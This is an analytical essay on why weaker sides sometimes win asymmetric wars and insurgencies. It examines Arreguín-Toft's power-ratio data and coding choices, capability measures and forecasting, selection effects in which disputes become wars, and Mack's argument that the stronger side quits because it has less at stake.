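# How materially weaker sides win asymmetric wars and insurgencies

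## What counts as a weaker side, a war and a win

An asymmetric conflict is a war in which one side has far more people, soldiers and weapons than the other. Well-known examples from the last century include France against the Algerian independence movement, the United States against North Vietnam, and the Soviet Union against the Afghan guerrillas of the 1980s. In each, the stronger state withdrew without achieving what it had fought for. Scholars of international relations have studied such defeats as a group since the 1970s, partly because they conflict with one of the field's oldest assumptions. Realism, the school of thought that sees states as rivals with no authority above them, ties victory in war to power, an idea as old as Thucydides, the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. Realists don't think troop numbers predict the outcome of every battle, but they expect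 them to when the gap is enormous. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, wrote in 1983 that an overwhelming advantage in forces very probably means a decisive victory.

Sides outmatched five to one win more often than the gap in power might suggest. Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005) counts 200 such wars between 1800 and 2003, of which the weaker side won 57, or 28.5 percent. The stronger side won the other 143, so power clearly matters. How surprising the 57 wins are depends on which wars he included and what he counted as a victory.

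### The terms

Material power is what a side can count and mobilise: soldiers, population, money, industry and weapons. It excludes courage, leadership and luck because nobody can measure them across two centuries of wars. The side with much more material power is the strong actor, and its opponent is the weak actor. These labels apply only within one war. Italy in 1935 was weak compared with Nazi Germany but strong compared with Ethiopia, which it invaded that year. Iraq was the strong actor when it seized Kuwait in 1990 and the weak actor a few months later, when a US-led coalition drove it out.

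Resolve is how much a side will endure before it gives up its aim, and interest is what it has at stake. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft 2001), a journal article with the same title as the later book, uses the two words interchangeably because resolve and interest rise and fall together in practice. They usually do, but a government can have a great deal at stake while its public is unwilling to continue the war, so the two words are worth keeping separate.

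An insurgency is a long armed struggle by irregular forces against a government or an occupier, which is called the incumbent. In an occupation, a foreign army controls a territory and governs it, or tries to, without annexing it.

Guerrilla warfare is a narrower term for a way of fighting in which small armed groups avoid pitched battle and make the stronger army lose soldiers, supplies, peace of mind and, above all, time. Arreguín-Toft adds that to keep going, guerrillas need a sanctuary, either physical (mountains, swamp, thick forest) or political (a border region that the enemy can't or won't control), and a population that will feed them, inform them and replace their dead. Insurgents don't always fight as guerrillas. The Vietnamese communists ran a guerrilla war in the villages of South Vietnam while their larger units met American troops in open battle and mostly lost. Some weaker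 sides have no insurgents at all, as when Japan attacked Russia in 1904 and one regular army fought another.

A conflict counts as a war only if it kills an average of at least 1,000 people a year in battle. This leaves out uprisings that the police crush in the first week, so the success rate of the insurgencies on the list is a poor guide to the chances of someone planning to start one. Arreguín-Toft also drops the few wars in which the balance of forces moved sharply towards equality before the end, because he wants to explain victories by sides that stayed weak. That may be why Mao Zedong's conquest of China in 1949 is not among the 197 wars listed in the 2001 article, although Arreguín-Toft names it as the model that later guerrillas copied. The list includes the Chinese civil war only for 1930 to 1935, a round that the government won.

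### The power ratio

The calculation needs four numbers. Take each side's population at the start of the war and multiply it by the size of its armed forces. Halve the strong side's product. Divide what remains by the weak side's product. If the answer is 5 or more, the war is asymmetric:

power ratio = ½ × (strong side's population × strong side's troops) ÷ (weak side's population × weak side's troops)

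Arreguín-Toft halves the stronger side's product because great powers have other commitments and can't devote all their resources to one small war. This turns his initial threshold of ten to one, based on the unhalved products, into five to one.

In 1965, when the United States sent combat troops to Vietnam, it had about 194 million people and 2.5 million in uniform. North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops. Multiplying population by troops gives 485 trillion for the United States, or 242.5 trillion after halving, and 4.86 trillion for North Vietnam. The ratio is about 50 to 1; Arreguín-Toft reports 49 to 1 for the two countries alone and 53 to 1 with the allies that sent combat troops. He grants that the United States never committed anything like half its people and half its army to Vietnam. That doesn't matter for his purpose, because the ratio measures what a side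 could have committed, and how much it chose to commit is part of what he wants to explain.

The United States had about ten times as many soldiers as North Vietnam and about ten times as many people. Multiplying these advantages gives a hundred to one, and halving that gives "fifty to one", which doesn't mean that there were fifty American soldiers for every North Vietnamese soldier. Similarly, a state reaches the threshold of five with a little over three times its opponent's population and a little over three times its troops. That is a large advantage, but it is smaller than "five to one" suggests, and a good general or favorable terrain might overcome it.

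Other scholars define asymmetry differently. T. V. Paul (2011), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book first published in 1994, defines an asymmetric conflict as a war between two states with unequal power resources, and sets the threshold at two to one. A state with twice its opponent's population and twice its troops would meet that threshold but score only 2 on Arreguín-Toft's scale. Paul asks why weaker states start wars, and he studies six, from the Japanese attack on Russia in 1904 to the Argentine invasion of the Falklands in 1982. Because his definition covers only wars between states, it excludes civil wars and colonial rebellions. Butler and Gates (2009), in *Asymmetry, Parity, and (Civil) War*, apply a continuous ratio of relative power to governments and rebels, running from a side with almost no capabilities up to equality. This ratio keeps more information than a cut-off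 does, but it doesn't produce a list of asymmetric wars whose winners one could count.

Arreguín-Toft leaves national income out of his power ratio because nobody kept the figures before the 1920s, though he thinks it is perhaps the most useful single measure of power. He leaves out technology because he treats it as something that multiplies power. He acknowledges that nuclear weapons and the difference between sea and land power distort the result, but calls the effect marginal. The ratio also omits military skill, and it ignores distance, so an American division counts the same in Texas as in the Mekong Delta. For many civil and colonial wars, no record survives of the forces each side committed, so some of the ratios must rest on rough estimates.

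"Marginal" is probably a fair description for the overall percentage, but it understates the problem for particular wars. The codes in the 2001 article imply that China was the strong actor in the Second Opium War of 1856 to 1860, which it lost to industrialised Britain and France. They imply the same of China against Japan in 1894 and of the Arab states against Israel in 1967. All three therefore count as victories for the weak, although the winners had better weapons or training and were weaker only in population. These wars have little in common with Algeria. Removing them would lower the weak side's share only to about 27 percent, but their inclusion means that some of the 57 winners were not poorly armed fighters who beat rich states.

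### The record by half-century

Arreguín-Toft found that the strong side's record gets worse with each half-century. The last column turns his percentages back into wars.

| Period | Asymmetric wars | Strong side won | Wars the weak side won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 4 |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 16 |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 15 |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 22 |

These add up to 198 wars. The other two of the 200 are the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, which he left out of the last period because they were too recent. His totals add up only if both are counted as strong-side wins.

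According to Arreguín-Toft, the decline looks the same with ten-year or five-year periods, so the choice of fifty-year periods didn't create it. The last figure is less certain than its decimal suggests, because it represents 21 wins by the stronger side in 43 wars, and recoding one war moves it by more than two percentage points. The claim that weak sides now win more often than not therefore depends on how a single war is coded.

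The kind of war changed too. Of the 23 wars since 1950 that the 2001 article lists as strong-side failures, eight are cases of a European empire giving up a colony: Tunisia, Morocco, Algeria, Cyprus, Cameroon, Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique. Arreguín-Toft concedes that colonial wars may be a special case, but replies that whatever makes them special must still cancel out an enormous advantage in power, so the puzzle remains. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the trend will continue now that there are hardly any colonies left to lose. A survey's starting date matters for the same reason. Deriglazova's *Great Powers, Small Wars* (2014) begins its survey of such wars after the Second World War, with British decolonisation as one of its two detailed cases. Any survey that begins there begins close to the point where strong states started to do worst.

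### What goes down as a win

Arreguín-Toft codes each war as 1 if the strong actor won and 0 if it didn't. Stalemates and wars that were still going on when he compiled the list get a 0, as defeats do. The Korean War, which ended in 1953 with an armistice close to the line where it had begun, counts as a win for the weak side.

Counting a draw as a failure for the strong side makes sense as a test of whether power decides wars, because a state with fifty times its enemy's resources shouldn't have to settle for one. But the 28.5 percent then measures how often the strong side failed to win, not how often the weak side got what it wanted. Since 1950 the article's list has 21 strong-side wins and 23 failures, and at least four of the failures look like draws: Korea, the Indian–Pakistani war of 1965, the Israeli–Egyptian fighting of 1969 and 1970, and the Chinese–Vietnamese border clashes of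 the mid-1980s. Leaving them out makes a modest difference, raising the strong side's share of wins from 48 percent to about 53. The long decline in that share is still clear, but the headline claim that the weak now win most of the time no longer holds.

Some doubtful codes favor the stronger side. The Cuban rebellion of 1895 to 1898 is coded as a strong-side win, presumably for Spain, but Spain lost the island in 1898 after the United States intervened.

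The choice of end date distorts a count of weak-side wins more than the treatment of draws does. Cambridge University Press, in its description of Arreguín-Toft's (2005) *How the Weak Win Wars*, presents Afghanistan in 2002 as a war that the United States won in a few months. In August 2021 the Taliban, whom that invasion had driven from power, retook Kabul. Whoever compiles the list has to decide whether this was one lost war of twenty years or a quick victory followed by a separate lost war. The same question arises for Chechnya, where Russia's failure from 1994 to 1996 counts as a weak-side win, but Russian troops returned in 1999 and retook the capital within months.

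Splitting one struggle into several wars, or combining several into one, also changes the number of weak-side wins. Vietnam supplies three: against France from 1945 to 1954, against the government of South Vietnam from 1960 to 1965, and against the United States after that. Portugal's African empire supplies three more, in Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique, although all three wars ended largely because of the 1974 coup in Lisbon. Treating these as six wars is defensible, but they aren't six independent tests. In the related study of civil wars, Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl built their own list for 1945 to 2016, reconsidering what makes a civil war one conflict and when it counts as continuing. When they reran several published studies on this list, they found that several important results about the causes and consequences of civil war depended heavily on the coding.

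The most important thing missing from the 0 is how the weak side won. Sometimes it beat the other army, as when Ethiopia destroyed an Italian force at Adwa in 1896 and Italy gave up the war. In Vietnam, by Arreguín-Toft's account, American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969, but the United States still left in 1973 because the war had taken too long and the public had turned against it. In Algeria, the French army used torture to break the insurgents' network in the capital in 1957. When the torture became public, it fed opposition in France and resistance in Algeria, and within about five years France had given up the country.

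In a French Ministry of Defence review of *How the Weak Win Wars. A theory of asymmetric conflict*, Adrien Schu focuses on Arreguín-Toft's admission that the communists had lost the military contest by 1969. If so, Schu argues, each side's will to carry on decided the war. Arreguín-Toft's answer is that the clash of strategies caused the delay that wore down American will. That claim applies to the whole set of wars and needs its own test. Both accounts agree that the American army left while it was winning the battles.

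The United States could leave Vietnam because it was fighting abroad and for a limited aim, an independent, non-communist South Vietnam. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, said in February 1966 that the United States did not intend to destroy or overthrow the government in Hanoi. North Vietnam could win by fighting on until the United States stopped, without threatening American territory or breaking the American army. A government at war with its own rebels can't withdraw in this way, so the rebels usually have to overthrow it, as Fidel Castro's did in Cuba in 1959. Cuba and Vietnam are both coded 0 despite this difference.

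## How well material power predicts who wins

Strong sides won 141 of the 198 wars that Arreguín-Toft sorts by half-century, or 71 percent. Whether that makes power a good predictor depends on what one compares it with, and on whether it predicts outcomes as well in ordinary disputes, where the gap in power is often much smaller than five to one and most disputes end without a war.

### Scoring a forecast against a guess

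Always predicting that the stronger side wins is correct for 141 of the 198 wars (71 percent), compared with about half for random guessing, so knowing which side is stronger helps a good deal in wars this lopsided. Also knowing when each war took place adds almost nothing to the number of correct predictions. Weak sides won 22 of the 43 wars after 1950, so predicting the weaker side for those wars raises the total by only one, to 142. This is odd given how far the strong side's success rate fell over the two centuries these wars cover.

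A count of correct calls ignores how confident each call was. Under the logarithmic rule, a common alternative, the forecaster gives a probability to every possible outcome, and her score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the one that happened. A perfect score is zero, and confident mistakes lower the score sharply. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules in an Absolute Grading Environment*, a paper on marking exams, includes the example of a student who puts 65 percent on the right answer and scores −0.43. With only 5 percent on the right answer, the student would have scored about −3.

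A forecaster who gives the strong side a 71 percent chance of winning each of the 198 wars scores −0.600 on average. This is the baseline, which uses only how often strong sides win and nothing about the particular war. A forecaster who instead uses the strong side's success rate in each half-century (88, 79, 65 and 49 percent) scores −0.553. This removes about 8 percent of the baseline's error, so knowing the date of a war improves the forecast, but not by much.

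Even the 8 percent overstates how well the rule predicts, because the same wars supplied both the success rates and the test. With enough details about each war, a rule could match all 198 outcomes and still be no help in predicting the next one. A fair test fits the rule to some wars and scores it on others, which statisticians call out-of-sample testing.

### The standard measure and a better one

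Most research on power between states uses an index from the Correlates of War project, which compiles data on wars and national resources going back to 1816. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists the index's six components: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. The index averages a country's shares of the world totals for these six measures. The capability ratio is one country's index divided by the sum of both countries' indexes. If one country has an index of 0.15 and the other 0.05, the first has a ratio of 0.75.

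In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle wrote that measures of material power were "no better than coin flips at predicting real military outcomes", although research on arms races, alliances and deterrence relied on them. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), Carroll and Kenkel tested the capability ratio on militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, and found it "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcome.

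Carroll and Kenkel then used the same data to build a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, which estimates how likely each of two countries is to win if they fight. It uses the components separately instead of averaging them. According to the notes to their replication data, they filled each gap in the historical figures several times with plausible values, a procedure called multiple imputation. They trained a set of machine-learning models on the completed data and combined the models' predictions. They report that the score predicts dispute outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio.

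The new score may still not predict very well, because it is ten times better than a ratio that was almost no help in predicting outcomes. If "better" means the share of the baseline's error that a predictor removes, the old ratio can't have removed more than about a tenth, since the new score can't remove more than all of it. "Barely better than random guessing" suggests the old ratio removed far less than that. If it removed 1 or 2 percent, the new score removes 10 or 20 percent and leaves most of the error.

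The comparison does show that much of the problem was the index. Averaging six shares treats a percentage point of the world's population as equal to a percentage point of its steel, in 1816 as in 2000. A flexible model can learn that population matters little without industry, or that steel became less important at some point. So power probably matters more than two generations of studies using the capability ratio suggest. It is hard to say how much more, because the model learned from past winners and will have picked up anything in the six figures that correlates with winning, some of which may not be power. Rich industrial countries may also have better officers, for example, or more useful allies.

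When Carroll and Kenkel reran 18 earlier analyses that had included power only as a background factor, their new measure usually improved the fit, both on the original data and out of sample. The textbook chapter gives less weight to the choice of measure. Its author has compared many measures and finds them all strongly correlated, so swapping one for another is unlikely to make a massive difference. Both could be right. Any sensible measure will rank the United States above Luxembourg, and pairs like that produce a high correlation across all possible pairs of countries. The measures may disagree more often on the pairs that get into disputes.

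*Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (Henderson and Bayer, 2013) compared wealth, democracy and relative military capability as explanations of victory in wars between states. All three helped, but capability had the strongest effect, followed by wealth and then democracy. States with greater capabilities also fought shorter wars. The democratic advantage depended on whether the study classed Israel as a Western or a non-Western democracy.

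Henderson and Bayer found relative capability to be the most powerful predictor of victory, while Carroll and Kenkel found it barely better than a guess. The findings differ partly because Henderson and Bayer studied wars and Carroll and Kenkel studied disputes, most of which stop well short of war. The two pairs also asked different questions. Henderson and Bayer compared the effect of capability with the effects of wealth and democracy, while Carroll and Kenkel measured how well capability forecasts outcomes. Suppose the stronger state wins 60 percent of wars and the weaker state 40 percent. With enough wars, a statistician could be nearly certain that this advantage is real, and it could easily be larger than the advantage from wealth or democracy. Yet a forecaster who always gives the stronger state a 60 percent chance would have an average log score of −0.673, against −0.693 for one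 who always says 50 percent, a reduction in error of only about 3 percent.

### What the index leaves out

One response is to count only the resources a state can use against others. Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that the usual indicators also include the resources a state needs to feed, police and protect its own people. He roughly estimated net resources by multiplying a country's GDP by its GDP per head.

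Suppose one country has 400 million people who each produce $500 a year, and another has 40 million who each produce $3,000. The first has ten times the population and the larger economy, $200 billion against $120 billion, but on Beckley's measure the second is 3.6 times as powerful. Surplus domestic product, a related measure described in the textbook chapter, subtracts what a population needs to survive. If survival costs $400 a person, the first country has a surplus of $40 billion and the second has $104 billion. China was in roughly the first country's position in the Second Opium War, but Arreguín-Toft counts it as the strong actor because his ratio uses people and troops. On a net measure, some of the wars he counts as victories for the weak would probably count as victories for the strong. Henderson and Bayer's finding that wealth helps even after controlling for military capability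 supports this.

Biddle thinks that measuring material power better won't be enough to predict who wins. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), he sorted existing theories of victory into three groups, which credit numbers, technology, or force employment, his term for the way an army uses its troops and weapons in battle. His own theory belongs to the third group. He argues that since about 1900, firepower has been so lethal that troops who advance in the open die in large numbers, however many of them there are. An army survives by spreading out, using cover, moving in small groups while others fire to suppress the enemy, and holding reserves in depth.

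In Biddle's view, the effect of a new weapon therefore depends on how the troops facing it are deployed. A longer-range gun is devastating against troops massed in a field but does little extra harm to troops who are hidden and scattered. One of his cases is Operation Goodwood in July 1944, when a British armoured attack in Normandy failed to break through a deep German position despite having far more tanks and aircraft than the defenders. According to a review published by Cambridge University Press in 2005, his book gives force employment as big a role as numbers and technology.

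Biddle's theory would explain why the ratio of resources poorly predicts who wins between armies of similar size. It explains less about Vietnam or Algeria, because he limits it to conventional warfare and excludes guerrilla war.

The index also ignores distance. A state's power tends to fade as it fights further from home, which scholars of war call the loss-of-strength gradient. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, argues that work on power and conflict has generally overlooked this effect. The article is about which pairs of states get into disputes, not who wins them, but correcting for distance could also change the estimated odds of winning. California is about 12,000 kilometres from Vietnam. If usable strength halved with every 4,000 kilometres, the American advantage over the North would shrink to an eighth, from about fifty to one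 to about six to one. This halving rate is invented, and aircraft and container ships have surely changed the true rate, but a modest rate is enough to reduce an extreme advantage to a large one.

These corrections all concern material power. Zeev Maoz's 1983 paper, *Resolve, Capabilities, and the Outcomes of Interstate Disputes*, also considered resolve. Across 164 disputes, relative resolve predicted who prevailed, but relative capabilities did not. Resolve is hard to test because an observer often sees it only in how a state behaves once the dispute has begun, and a state that is about to win may well behave more firmly. Even if Maoz's result is right, capabilities could still matter a great deal, because states can see each other's armies before a dispute starts and those that expect to lose can stay out of it.

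### Which disputes become wars

Only some disputes turn into wars, and those that do aren't a representative sample of all disputes. This is called the selection effect. In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes between a strong side and a weak one, the weak side has little hope in 80, and the strong side would win a war 95 percent of the time. In the other 20, the weak side has an advantage such as mountainous terrain or a foreign patron, and the strong side would win only 60 percent of the time.

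| | Hopeless disputes that become wars | Open disputes that become wars | Strong side's wins | Strong side's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every dispute becomes a war | 80 | 20 | 76 + 12 = 88 of 100 | 88% |
| The weak side yields in 70 hopeless disputes | 10 | 20 | 9.5 + 12 = 21.5 of 30 | 72% |

The strong side is equally strong in both rows, and the weak side's chances in each kind of dispute are the same. But the weak side wins 28 percent of the wars in the second row, compared with 12 percent in the first, because most of the weak sides that would have lost gave way before fighting, so their disputes were never recorded as wars.

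The example's 28 percent is very close to Arreguín-Toft's 28.5 percent only by coincidence, since the example's numbers are invented. But the example does show that weak sides can win 28.5 percent of the wars on the list even if weak sides in general have much worse odds. How well the record predicts a side's chances depends on how that side came to be fighting. A government that could have given way but chose war after weighing its chances carefully is a reasonable match for the wars on the list. A government whose enemy means to destroy it whatever it concedes is closer to the first row of the table, as is a rebel movement that starts fighting without much thought about its chances.

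Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that war requires uncertainty about something that matters. If both sides could see how a war would end, the side that was going to lose could offer roughly what it would lose anyway, and both would avoid the deaths and expense of fighting. The two governments can see the same armies and economies that an analyst can, and their offers already take these into account. A crisis becomes a war because of whatever remains, which in a statistical model falls in the error term, the part that the measured variables don't explain. Gartzke therefore expects that researchers may become good at predicting crises, but will probably do little better than chance at predicting which crises become wars.

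If this is right, the measurable balance of power should also be a poor predictor of who wins wars, because a government that everyone, itself included, saw as hopelessly outmatched would usually have settled instead of fighting. This gives a second explanation for why the capability ratio predicts poorly, and it would hold even if the index measured power perfectly.

States seem to be poor at choosing their wars. Dan Lindley and Ryan Schildkraut counted 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991 and found that the side that started the war won 55 percent of them. They treat an initiator's defeat as a sign of miscalculation because they assume that states start wars intending to win. The figure also fits Gartzke's account, in which the wars that happen are the ones whose outcomes looked uncertain in advance. But a government may start a war it expects to lose if peace is bad enough.

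Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020), in *A Theory of Power Wars*, build that possibility into a formal model. Two players share a fixed sum of 1. In peace, player A gets a share *p*, which reflects its political power, such as its hold on the institutions that divide things up. In war, A wins everything with probability *m*, its share of military power, and each side pays a cost *c*, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A prefers war when

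*m* − *c* > *p*, which is the same as *c* < *m* − *p*.

Because *c* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the probability of war is *m* − *p*, the gap between what a side could expect from fighting and what it gets in peace. The balance of military power alone doesn't determine whether they fight. Two sides stay at peace if the division of benefits matches their relative power, whether they are equal or very unequal. When the players also look ahead to a second round, in which the winner of an indecisive war has more military and political power than before, the incentive to fight can be even larger.

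The model is one answer to T. V. Paul's question of why weaker sides start wars. In the model, a colonised people with a tenth of the military power and no say at all (*m* = 0.1, *p* = 0) will rebel in a tenth of cases, although it expects to lose nine wars in ten. Carroll and Kenkel found a matching pattern in data on states. When they reran a 2008 study by William Reed and colleagues with their new score, conflict was always most likely where the state with the fewest benefits had a preponderance of power, contrary to the original study's conclusion.

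The model implies that selection can distort the record in either direction. Suppose there are 100 lopsided disputes, in which the strong side would win a war 95 percent of the time, and 100 closer ones, in which it would win 60 percent of the time. If all 200 became wars, it would win 77.5 percent of them.

If the strong side already gets 90 percent of the benefits in the lopsided disputes and 30 percent in the closer ones, the model produces 5 lopsided wars and 30 closer ones, and the strong side wins 65 percent of them. This is the distortion in the table above. If it instead already gets 50 percent in the lopsided disputes and 55 percent in the closer ones, the model produces 45 lopsided wars and 5 closer ones, and the strong side wins about 92 percent, so the record exaggerates its advantage. The second case might describe an expanding empire that keeps attacking poorly armed neighbours.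 It could be one reason why strong sides did so well in the early nineteenth century, though nobody can check this without a list of the disputes that never became wars.

In a partial list of recent crises between states, those with grave stakes led to conflict about 70 percent of the time and those with less grave stakes about 37 percent, according to *Revenge of the Experts*, a post by the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. If the same holds for wars against much weaker opponents, sides that cared a great deal are overrepresented in the historical record, and some weak winners may be in it because they cared so much.

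### Interstate wars, insurgencies and the size of the gap

Nearly all the tests so far concern disputes and wars between states, partly because of the available data. The Correlates of War index scores countries using measures such as steel output and urban population, and the Algerian independence movement of the 1950s had no steel output or urban population of its own. Researchers could assign it a share of Algeria's, but France governed Algeria at the time. For civil wars, researchers often look at how close to the capital the rebels fight to estimate their strength instead. A government's reach tends to shrink with distance, so rebels who can fight near the capital are probably strong.

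The substitute hasn't proved very useful for predicting how civil conflicts end, at least in one recent attempt. That attempt used the location of the fighting to predict what peace agreements signed between 1990 and 2021 would contain, and models without the fighting data did about as well. The result isn't direct evidence about who wins, since it covers only conflicts in which the sides signed an agreement. Distance from the capital may also be a bad measure of strength for rebels who want to secede, since they don't need to take the capital.

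There is decent evidence that material power helps states beat other states, but much thinner evidence about how far it helps them beat insurgents. We can't assume from Henderson and Bayer's result that power has the same effect in a guerrilla war. An army can use extra soldiers and shells directly against another army, but it may have no targets for them when insurgents avoid battle.

Weak sides have won more often than their share of military power would predict. In the formal model, a side's chance of winning equals that share, so a side outmatched five to one would win one war in six, and a side outmatched fifty to one about one in fifty. Weak sides won 57 of the 200 wars on Arreguín-Toft's list. The stronger side had at least a five-to-one advantage in all of them, so the model would predict at most 33 weak-side wins.

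Some of this excess comes from how he computes the ratio, since a score of five can mean an advantage of little more than three to one in people and in troops. At three to one, weak sides would have about 24 percent of the power and be expected to win up to 48 wars. Excluding the draws and the three victories over populous but badly armed or badly trained opponents leaves about 50 wins in 193 wars, or 26 percent. That is only slightly above the 24 percent limit, but the limit assumes every war was right at the threshold, and the ratio in Vietnam was fifty to one. Weak sides still seem to win more often than their share of power would suggest, but by a smaller margin than the headline figure implies.

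A single success rate for all wars above five to one can't show whether the weak side's chances keep falling as the gap widens. One could compare narrower bands, but selection would distort that comparison too. Suppose that half of all disputes are hopeless for the weak side at five to one, that 90 percent are hopeless at fifty to one, and that the rest are open. Suppose also that, as before, the strong side wins 95 percent of the time in hopeless disputes and 60 percent in open ones. If every dispute became a war, the strong side would win 77.5 percent of wars at five to one and 91.5 percent at fifty to one. If the weak side instead gave way whenever its position was hopeless, the strong side would win 60 percent of the remaining wars at both ratios.

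Out of every 100 weak sides, 50 give way without a fight at the smaller gap and 90 at a gap ten times larger. The extra power makes 40 more concede, but they don't appear in a list of wars. Anyone looking only at those wars would conclude that the tenfold increase makes no difference.

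## What each side has at stake and how long it will pay

The strong side's advantage in soldiers and money matters only while it is willing to use them. France could have stayed in Algeria after 1962, and the United States could have kept fighting in Vietnam after 1973. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) that the stronger side gives up because it has less at stake, and that it has less at stake because its opponent can't invade it. Arreguín-Toft later tried to improve on this explanation.

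### Total for one side, limited for the other

The war was total for the Vietnamese communists, who could lose their country, but limited for the United States, which could lose the war and carry on much as before. Mack thought this difference was so obvious that nobody had worked out what followed from it.

A government fighting a limited war doesn't mobilise fully, partly because its public wouldn't accept it and partly because the government doesn't expect to need to. At its peak in 1968, the American force in Vietnam was about a quarter of 1 percent of the American population. If insurgents destroy such a force, the government can physically raise another, so the insurgents can win only if politics prevents it.

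A limited war has to compete with everything else a government does. Britain suspended elections during the Second World War and governed by coalition, since nearly everyone agreed that defeating Germany came first. Americans were under no such pressure to put Vietnam ahead of welfare programmes. As the war grew, so did taxes, inflation and the draft, and the people bearing these burdens began to ask why they should.

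American soldiers in Vietnam also questioned whether the war was worth fighting. American troops had fought well against Germany and Japan, but the last years in Vietnam brought desertion, mutinies and the murder of officers who were too eager to send them on dangerous patrols. Mack thinks that even moral judgments depend on the stakes. The bombing of German cities caused little outrage in Britain, while napalm in Vietnam caused a great deal in the United States, and he attributes this to the difference in stakes rather than to Americans being kinder.

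The government then has less time for its other aims because it must spend time defending the war. If the anti-war side grows large enough, it can force the leaders to end the war without persuading them.

If the stronger side spreads its army out to control territory, its small garrisons are open to attack, but if it concentrates its troops, it leaves the rest of the country to the insurgents. Reinforcements would solve this military problem but increase public opposition at home. Withdrawing some troops would calm the public but expose those who remain.

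Occupation tends to unite the weaker side, because it gives groups that would otherwise quarrel a common enemy. Mack doesn't claim this always happens. In Malaya, where the insurgents were mostly Chinese, the Malays didn't join them. In much of occupied Europe, most people preferred surrender to resistance until Germany began to lose. People with everything at stake will keep fighting only if it seems to have some chance of working.

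The insurgents need to survive and keep inflicting losses. They don't need to win battles, although a battle can help them if it changes minds in the stronger side's capital.

### Dien Bien Phu, Tet and Algeria

In 1954 the Vietnamese communists captured the French base at Dien Bien Phu. By Mack's count, only 3 percent of the French forces in Indochina took part in the battle. France could have replaced the men, and the United States was paying for most of the war. But the defeat left the government unable to persuade anyone to send more troops, and France withdrew.

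The Tet offensive of 1968, a wave of communist attacks across South Vietnam, was a defeat for the attackers measured by casualties, but it was the turning point against the United States. President Johnson decided not to run for another term, and the government for the first time refused the army's request for reinforcements, some 200,000 men. The communists won the battle at Dien Bien Phu and lost militarily at Tet, yet the political result was much the same, which is good evidence that battlefield results did not decide the outcome.

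In Algeria the change happened slowly. When the rebellion began in 1954, the French interior minister, François Mitterrand, said that the only negotiation was war. France raised its force to 400,000 men and made concessions that always fell short of the rebels' latest demands. By 1962 President de Gaulle had granted the rebels more than they had first asked for, with the support of most French voters. Torture by the army turned some people against the war, but Mack thinks the war's toll on the French themselves mattered more. Most of them had no more sympathy for the Algerian rebels than most Americans had for the Vietnamese communists.

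Pressure from an ally, like dissent at home, can evidently force an outside power to withdraw from such a war. Mack concludes that dissent at home was the cause wherever this has happened, but his own evidence contradicts him. He writes that the critical factor in Indonesia was an American threat to cut off aid to the Netherlands unless it settled with the nationalists.

Mack's theory naturally fits the finished wars he built it on, so the two wars still going on when he wrote are a better test. He finished the main text before the 1974 coup in Lisbon, and it described a Portuguese ruling elite divided over whether the country's African wars were worth fighting. The coup soon ended those wars, as one would expect from his theory. He was wrong about Northern Ireland, where he thought British opinion was turning and only the time and manner of Britain's departure were unsettled, but Britain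 did not leave.

Mack had a possible explanation for this in the same article. Settlers whose position depends on the outcome will bitterly resist a withdrawal, and he counted the Protestants of Northern Ireland among them. He seems to have underestimated how much their resistance mattered in a place where they were the majority.

### A war of attrition in numbers

A simple model makes the logic easier to check. Suppose that each side puts a value on its aim and pays a fixed cost for every year of war, and that neither can destroy the other's ability to fight. Each quits when its total cost reaches the value of its aim:

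years a side will last = value of its aim ÷ yearly cost

Suppose the strong side values victory at 10 and loses 1 a year, while the weak side values survival at 100 and loses 5 a year. If each side fights until its losses equal the value it places on the outcome, the strong side lasts 10 years and the weak side lasts 20. The weak side loses five times as much each year but still wins, because it values the outcome ten times as much. In general, the weak side outlasts the strong side when the weak-to-strong ratio of their values is greater than the weak-to-strong ratio of their yearly losses.

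| Change | Strong side lasts | Weak side lasts | Who quits first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 years | 20 years | Strong side |
| Strong side values victory at 25 | 25 | 20 | Weak side |
| Strong side's yearly cost falls to 0.4 | 25 | 20 | Weak side |
| Weak side values its aim at only 40 | 10 | 8 | Weak side |
| Both sides' costs double | 5 | 10 | Strong side |
| Weak side's cost triples, strong side's rises by 30 percent | 7.7 | 6.7 | Weak side |
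| The same, and the weak side's value rises to 150 | 7.7 | 10 | Strong side |

The last three rows are about escalation. Fighting harder doesn't help the strong side if it raises both sides' losses in the same proportion, because the strong side then only quits sooner. Escalation has to hurt the enemy much more than it hurts the strong side, without making the enemy more determined. The American bombing of North Vietnam may have failed because it strengthened the enemy's resolve. Arreguín-Toft cites the journalist Stanley Karnow, who wrote that the raids rekindled nationalism and brought people who disliked communist rule into the resistance.

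Secrecy can also help a strong side fight longer by limiting political opposition to the war. According to Mack, American bombing produced more civilian refugees in Laos than in Vietnam but caused much less controversy because reporters couldn't reach the battle zones.

The model's least realistic assumption is that yearly costs stay fixed. Mack expects domestic quarrels to raise the strong side's costs over time. If they start at 1 and rise by half a point each year (1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3), the strong side reaches its limit of 10 after five years instead of ten. But its stake can also grow once it has put its reputation behind the war. If costs stay at 1 a year and the value of victory rises by half a point a year, the strong side lasts 20 years, as long as the weak side, and it would win if the value rose any faster.

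The rule for quitting is also open to objection, because a government that reasoned carefully would ignore its past losses and consider only those still to come. After nine years of war, it would willingly fight for a tenth if it expected the enemy to give up by then. The rule probably describes how long a public will tolerate a war better than it describes how a cabinet decides whether to continue one.

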